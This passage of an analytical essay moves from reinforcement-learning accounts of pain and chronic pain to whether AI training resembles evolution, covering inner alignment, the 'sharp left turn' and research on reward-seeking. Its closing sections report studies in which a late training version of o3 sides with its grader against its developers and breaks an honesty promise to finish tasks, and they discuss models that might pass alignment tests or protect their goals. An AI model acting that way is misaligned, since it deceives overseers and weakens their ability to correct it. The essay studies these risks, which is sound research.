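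Animals can affect how long they live, so the equivalence fails for them too. But a bonus for every moment of life would make a long life more attractive, which should encourage an animal to protect its body. The maze shows that shifting the scale can change behaviour, but not that pain has to be negative.

A Hacker News commenter proposed a different reason. If ordinary life has a reward of 1, a burn 0 and the relief afterwards 2, people might burn themselves to enjoy the relief. However, the burn and relief total 2, the same as two ordinary moments. Centring the scale on zero, so that the burn is −1 and the relief 1, makes both totals 0. On either scale, the danger is relief that more than makes up for the injury. Another commenter objected that some people who self-harm find relief in it. For them, relief from earlier distress may outweigh the pain, so a negative signal doesn't guarantee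 avoidance.

A constant term in the reward can also affect a learner when it would make no difference to a perfect planner. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) trained agents to find food on a grid of 49 squares. The food moved to another corner after every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life. Some agents subtracted a "pain" term from their reward, based on an estimate of whether they were in pain. In the "chronic pain" version, harmful and harmless observations were equally likely whether or not the agent was in pain, so the estimate stayed at about 0.78 and the agent in effect received a fixed penalty at every step.

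Tomasik's argument implies that this penalty should not change the best behaviour, because every life was the same length. But among agents otherwise rewarded only for food, the best one without pain reached food on 1,587 steps on average, the best with normal pain on 3,102 and the best with chronic pain on 4,143. A likely reason is that a penalty pushes the agent to explore by making every familiar action look worse than an untried one. The agents also differed in other settings, such as learning rate, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

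The researchers searched through 312,130 reward functions and selected only for how much food the agents found. By their measure, the best chronic-pain agent had negative well-being for its entire life. Evolution likewise selects for reproduction, so it does not remove pain that helps an animal reproduce. But chronic pain did not reliably help the agents. In another group, it produced both the best result and the worst.

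### When the check is wrong

Chronic pain is a serious problem for any theory that treats pain as an accurate measure of damage. *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences* reports that it affects more than 30 per cent of people worldwide, and that pain can outlast an injury or arise without one. Placebos show that expectations also change pain. In a simple Bayesian account, the brain averages the pain it expects with the signal from the nerves, weighting each by how reliable it seems. A person's beliefs therefore affect the signal that is supposed to check them. For example, if a patient expects a pain of 2, the nerves signal 6 and the two have equal weight, the patient feels 4.

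*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) also reviews evidence that the brain reduces pain when other goals are more important, so it does have something like an off switch. A weaker version of Gwern's claim still holds, because people can't use this switch just by deciding to, and a patient can't choose to believe in a placebo.

Ben Seymour and other neuroscientists model pain as a teaching signal within reinforcement learning. The learner compares the pain it receives with the pain it expected and changes its prediction by a fraction of the difference. If a patient expects a pain level of 6 from bending a knee after surgery but feels only 2, a learner that corrects half the error will expect 4 next time. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* uses the same example to explain why people can learn as much from the absence of expected pain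 as from its presence. In these models, pain is an ordinary negative reward set by evolution. They are compatible with Gwern's argument but work without his idea of an outer loss.

Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) explain how the check can fail. In *Homeostasis after injury*, they simulate a patient who doesn't know whether an injury has healed. Demanding activity is worth 100 if the injury has healed and −400 if it hasn't. Rest is worth −100 if it has healed and 100 if it hasn't. If both are equally likely, activity is worth −150 on average and rest is worth 0, but a patient who knew whether the injury had healed could get 100 either way. It therefore makes sense to test the injury by moving it, even though this reduces the patient's reward by 4 if the injury is still there.

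When the researchers raised that cost to 16, the simulated patient preferred to do nothing, which had a low cost but revealed little. It often continued to believe it was injured after the injury had healed. The model treats lasting pain as the strength of this belief, so the pain persisted too. The patient couldn't remove the cost, which discouraged the one action that would have corrected the belief. Evolution can improve the pain system over generations, but it can't correct a false alarm in one person's back. The researchers chose the values by hand and have not yet fitted the model to patients, so the model shows a possible route to chronic pain but not how common that route is.

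### What pain adds to inherited caution

If evolution can shape behaviour directly, why does it need pain at all? Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, tested this with 2,000 simulated floor-layers whose knees wore out at different, unknown rates. Each worker divided his time among activities so as to

maximise the sum of (a × y), while keeping the sum of (a × c) at or below τ

where a is the share of time spent on an activity, y is what it yields, c is how much the worker remembers it hurting, and τ is a fixed limit. Gwern's pain is a price, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Maass's is a ceiling, which no reward can buy off.

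Workers without the signal lasted until age 55.2 on average, while those who felt and remembered pain lasted until 59.6 and produced more over their careers. No worker's career was shorter with the signal. Workers who felt pain but forgot it after each day gained only about one year, because their knees stopped hurting when they changed activities, so they went back to the harmful, better-paid work.

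When Maass instead trained agents across a population, pain added only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output. Training had already produced most of the caution that pain would have added. Pain was most useful for information the outer loop couldn't supply in advance, such as how fast a particular knee would wear. This gives a clearer reason for a middle level than Gwern's general claim that people plan badly. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) suggests how such a signal might get its strength. In its simulation, a body learned how much injuries should suppress its activity, and the suppression was stronger when injuries did more harm.

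Maass gave his agents no feelings, yet the signal protected them. This supports a commenter on telotortium's thread who asked why evolution would need conscious pain when a number could drive the same behaviour. Gwern answers that the motivation is the feeling, much as an itch is a sensation joined to an urge to scratch. If so, anything with the right kind of motivation would feel pain, and the feeling would need no separate explanation. Many philosophers would reject that identity, but the argument about planning doesn't depend on it. Gwern also says that pain that didn't motivate would not count as pain, which is hard to reconcile with the two rows of his table that describe pain without motivation.

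### Fatigue and procrastination

Gwern extends the argument to mental effort, drawing on a 2013 theory by Kurzban and colleagues that effort feels unpleasant because of its opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could be doing. An older theory, that willpower runs out as the brain uses up glucose, doesn't explain why merely tasting sugar water seems to restore willpower or why hard thinking burns hardly any extra calories. In the newer theory, if a task earns 5 points an hour and the best alternative earns 8, a person who stays with the task loses 3 points an hour. Nobody can keep track of every alternative, so Gwern suggests that the brain uses a crude timer, with discomfort that grows until the person stops or gets a reward. On this view, procrastination is "a psychic version of pain", and dividing a job into small parts helps because the rewards come more often.

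Gwern's evidence that people need fatigue as a check is weak. He mentions amphetamine users who end up alphabetising their bookcases, and the cyclist Jure Robič, who rode through hallucinations and later died while cycling, but he doesn't show that ignoring fatigue caused the death. Fatigue also lacks pain's main advantage, which is that nerves respond to tissue damage. No organ detects missed opportunities, so the brain has to estimate them, and fatigue therefore uses one estimate to check another.

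Gwern also suggests that burnout may follow when someone overrides fatigue for too long, and that depression may force people to search their past for mistakes. These ideas concern only unpleasant states that interrupt or redirect behaviour, so they aren't a general theory of emotion. One objection is that people also become depressed when a spouse dies of old age, even though they did nothing wrong. Gwern replies that the mourner may be mistaken in thinking they did nothing wrong. The same reply would work whenever nobody could find a mistake, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

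## Does AI training resemble evolution shaping brains?

Evolution built human brains that learn and plan, and people now want many things besides descendants. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training could similarly produce AI systems with goals their developers never intended. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same kind of two-level process, but it has played little direct part in the dispute. The clearest link is a comment Gwern left in 2020 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate.

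The thread discussed work by the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind, which trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks and found that it kept improving at new ones after they froze its weights. Some readers took this as evidence that training tends to create a second optimiser without anyone designing it. Critics replied that the result was elementary, because anyone choosing between options of unknown value must use earlier results. One suggested that the network might simply repeat whichever choice had recently earned the most reward. Gwern answered that this rule would need only one neuron, whereas these networks seemed to track everything an ideal Bayesian learner would. He also repeated a quotation from his essay, in which Michael Duff compares this kind of training to compiling a learning strategy and loading it into an agent. Gwern's answer is about how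 well the networks learn, and it gives no reason to think they have goals of their own, which is what worries safety researchers.

### Three ways to match the loops

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms used in this debate in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that serve some goal. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the model's own goal matches the training objective. They compare evolution to gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, and the brain to the trained model.

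Humans are then an example of failed inner alignment. Natural selection favored traits that spread genes, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of sucralose. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to calories, but people later invented this sweetener, which has almost none. An observer in the Stone Age would have had trouble predicting this, because people who ate, mated and raised children looked much like people who wanted to spread their genes. The difference became obvious only when people had the technology to satisfy their desires without spreading their genes. Gwern accepts the biological half of the argument, and quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than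 as fitness-maximizers".

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison but thinks evolution succeeded. There are about eight billion humans, far more than any other ape, so larger brains have served human genes very well. He measures success by the number of gene copies across the species, regardless of individuals' motives. One weakness is that this measures only the results so far. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what happens as the inner learner becomes more powerful, and birth rates in most rich countries are already below replacement. Cannell's standard also allows many individual failures, so it would suit AI systems that can each do only limited damage, but not one that could do irreversible damage by itself.

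Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes the same two levels in a program learning to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm turns pixels into moves, and an outer one edits the inner algorithm, much as evolution edited the brain. But Byrnes doubts that people will build advanced AI this way. He expects them to write the main learning algorithm themselves, after which the AI will learn much as a person does over a lifetime. In that case, the programmers correspond to evolution, and their choice of architecture, reward and settings corresponds to the genome. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also compares training with learning during a lifetime.

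A good reason to agree with them is that an evolutionary search has to run a whole lifetime of learning to score a single design. This took a lot of computation even for the small networks of Midler and Pan Vazquez. Byrnes does accept that automated search may supply parts of the design, as it did when DeepMind used it to discover a learning rule.

If Byrnes and Pope are right, the brain's reward system rewards sweetness, sex and company rather than genetic fitness, and people came to want roughly those things. People's taste for sucralose then looks like the result of a badly chosen reward, which is a failure of outer alignment. Developers can also choose a reward badly, but they can at least read the one they wrote.

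A third mapping puts the inner loop inside the finished model. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers, but it can learn from examples in its prompt. It can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and change its approach partway through. The outer loop is then gradient descent, the slow process that produced these abilities.

| Proposed by | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a brain's learning and planning |
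|---|---|---|
| Hubinger; Yudkowsky and Soares | Gradient descent | The trained model's search for ways to reach a goal |
| Byrnes; Pope | Designers' choices | Gradient descent |
| Researchers who study learning within a prompt | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt or a chain of thought |

Gwern's own examples use gradient descent as both the fast and the slow process. In capture-the-flag, it trained each agent while a slower outer process selected among the agents. In the maze, it was the slow process, and it produced a network that could learn from memory. A large AI project can contain all these pairs of processes at once, so the disagreement is mainly about which pair most influences a system's goals.

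### What each generation throws away

Pope disputes the "sharp left turn", Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour does not. Human history seems to offer a precedent, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change, but Pope argues that this jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. The animals in a generation together take many billions of learning steps. Everything they learned is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction slightly change the mix of inherited traits. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, what they learned began to accumulate.

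AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. In another version of the post, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope points out that a fixed amount of computation is best used to train one large model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Developers do start each new model from scratch, but if a new model takes ten times as much computation as the last, reusing all the old work would save at most a tenth of that computation.

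Gradient descent also changes the learner more directly than evolution does. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. Genes can't specify those connections one by one, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network after every batch of examples. If a model starts to behave badly in training, correction can begin at the next step, while evolutionary correction has to wait until the next generation.

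However, these corrections depend on what the model does, not why. Suppose one model tells the truth because it values honesty, and another because it expects a higher score. If they give the same answers, they get the same scores. More frequent training can make both more truthful without making the second model value honesty.

Training on chains of thought also makes the contrast with evolution less sharp. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 solutions, each 10,000 word fragments long, before updating the weights once. The model then takes ten million small steps of reasoning for each outer-loop update, and its reasoning text is discarded after the solutions are scored. This resembles Pope's description of an animal generation. The large difference is that the update makes the words of successful solutions more likely, so part of what the model worked out survives in its weights, whereas animals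 don't inherit their parents' learning in this way.

AI training would resemble evolution more closely if agents worked for weeks between updates and kept what they learned in notes. They could then share discoveries without changing their weights, much as humans pass on discoveries through culture. Pope's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary training than for a society of agents with lasting memories.

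### Failures that end the experiment

When agents learn the wrong thing, Gwern expects the outer loop to "eventually recover from the mistake" by changing them or abandoning them for more successful lineages. This requires many attempts, and one failure must leave the other lineages alive. Bankruptcy usually meets both conditions, because a failed bakery doesn't destroy the rest of the town.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to overpower humanity would meet neither condition. Developers can correct weaker systems repeatedly, but the first system with that ability has to be safe already, since its failure would leave nobody to build a better one. If ten such systems each had a 5 per cent chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 60 per cent. Selection couldn't improve those odds after a disaster, because nobody would survive it.

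The strongest reply is that weaker systems fail first. If their faults resemble those of stronger systems, developers can learn from many survivable failures before the dangerous attempt, and the frequent corrections Pope describes would help them do so. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the resemblance, because a system that can't take control has had no chance to show what it would do if it could. The billions of steps Pope cites and the eight billion humans Cannell cites don't settle this disagreement.

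Copying creates another difficulty because every copy can make the same mistake. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of AI copies that share one policy and all face the same situation, for example an AI assistant's choice between sending a document and withholding it. If every copy takes the action that humans don't reward, none remains, however many there were.

Some made-up numbers show what this does to selection. Suppose humans reward sending the document in 80 per cent of generations and withholding it in the rest, and they keep and multiply only the copies that chose correctly. A lineage that always sends the document is wrong only 20 per cent of the time, but it dies out the first time humans want the document withheld. If a share f of the copies sends it, long-run growth depends on

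0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.8. The copies in that lineage are wrong 32 per cent of the time, yet it survives, because in every generation some of them are right. Gwern expected exact copying to help companies evolve. It can also make every copy fail on the same day.

### Selection inside a training run

*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* points out that the brain has inspired several useful parts of deep learning, including convolutional networks for images and the replay of stored experiences. It identifies no equivalent contribution from evolution and concludes that the brain is the better guide.

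Population genetics now has something to offer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation, which Gwern had applied to companies, for reinforcement learning in language models. Let s measure some trait of an answer, such as agreement with the user. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then:

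change in average s = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

The members of the population are possible answers, not models. A training step doesn't change how flattering an answer is, so Δs is zero and only the first term, selection, remains. Suppose 20 per cent of answers follow the user's hint, and one step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share rises to 30 per cent, whether or not the reward was meant to encourage agreement. A trait can spread because it tends to appear in the same answers as whatever earned the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

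They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across runs in which the hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, the equation closely matched the change in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for predicting, before reinforcement learning starts, how it will change a model. The developers combined how common a behaviour already was with how much better than average it scored, and this predicted later changes more accurately than the starting frequency alone. In their formula, a behaviour found in 10 per cent of answers gains ten times as much weight per batch as one found in 1 per cent, if both have the same average advantage. A rare behaviour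 can therefore stay rare for a long time even when it scores above average.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning involves selection in an exact mathematical sense. They are much weaker evidence that trained models resemble human brains, because hitchhiking can spread an unwanted habit through a model that has no goals.

### Do models come to pursue the reward?

Humans rarely pursue genetic fitness, but early humans could not have formed the concept. A language model can read about reinforcement learning and infer that a grader is scoring its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to pursue what the grader rewards.

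The difficulty is that a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave alike whenever the two agree. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while the developers preferred single ones. For the other, they reversed the preferences. If R is the rate of double quotation marks, the measure is

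R(grader wants double, developers want single) − R(grader wants single, developers want double)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that changes near 0 or 100 per cent would still show up.)

An earlier design had failed because it described only one authority's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. When the test described two authorities with opposing wishes, it correctly identified which one specially trained models had learned to please.

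Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

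| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership each time, so the late version was mostly following the grader against its developers. This is strong evidence that frequent correction is not enough to give a model the intended goal. The model also moved toward the training signal, not away from it as the story of humans and genetic fitness would suggest. In Hubinger's terms, its goal came closer to the training objective but was still not the one its developers wanted.

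The experiment can't show whether the model values high scores for their own sake or wants them for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Either motive would produce the same choices while a grader was present, but the two could lead to very different behaviour without one. The results also apply only to the tasks tested, and are weak evidence of how the released version of o3, which had safety training, behaves.

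Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This suggests that the amount or kind of training matters, but it doesn't refute the result for o3, because it was a course project on a model with different training.

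The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which a habit of thinking about the grader competes with skills specific to each task. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds. A specific skill gains 5 points per round, but only on its own task, while the general habit gains 1 point per round on every task. With two tasks of 50 rounds each, a specific skill reaches 250 points and the general habit reaches 100. With ten tasks of 10 rounds each, a specific skill reaches only 50, while the general habit still reaches 100.

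The advantage depends on the habit carrying over between tasks. A commenter objected that thinking about the grader may be useless without the specific skills a task requires, in which case a model might do better to focus on those. The author agrees that many of the assumptions are unrealistic and proposes testing them in small models where researchers can measure each quantity. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the wider problem with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods. The framework covers how traits spread but doesn't address what a reward-seeking model would do when nobody is grading it.

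Reward-seeking is hard for any backstop to catch, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets high scores, and selection on those scores keeps it. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may also do well on tests of alignment. An outer loop could still remove it by selecting on results that the grader has no access to, such as harm to users after release. But the model would already be in use by then, so this correction works only if the harm is survivable.
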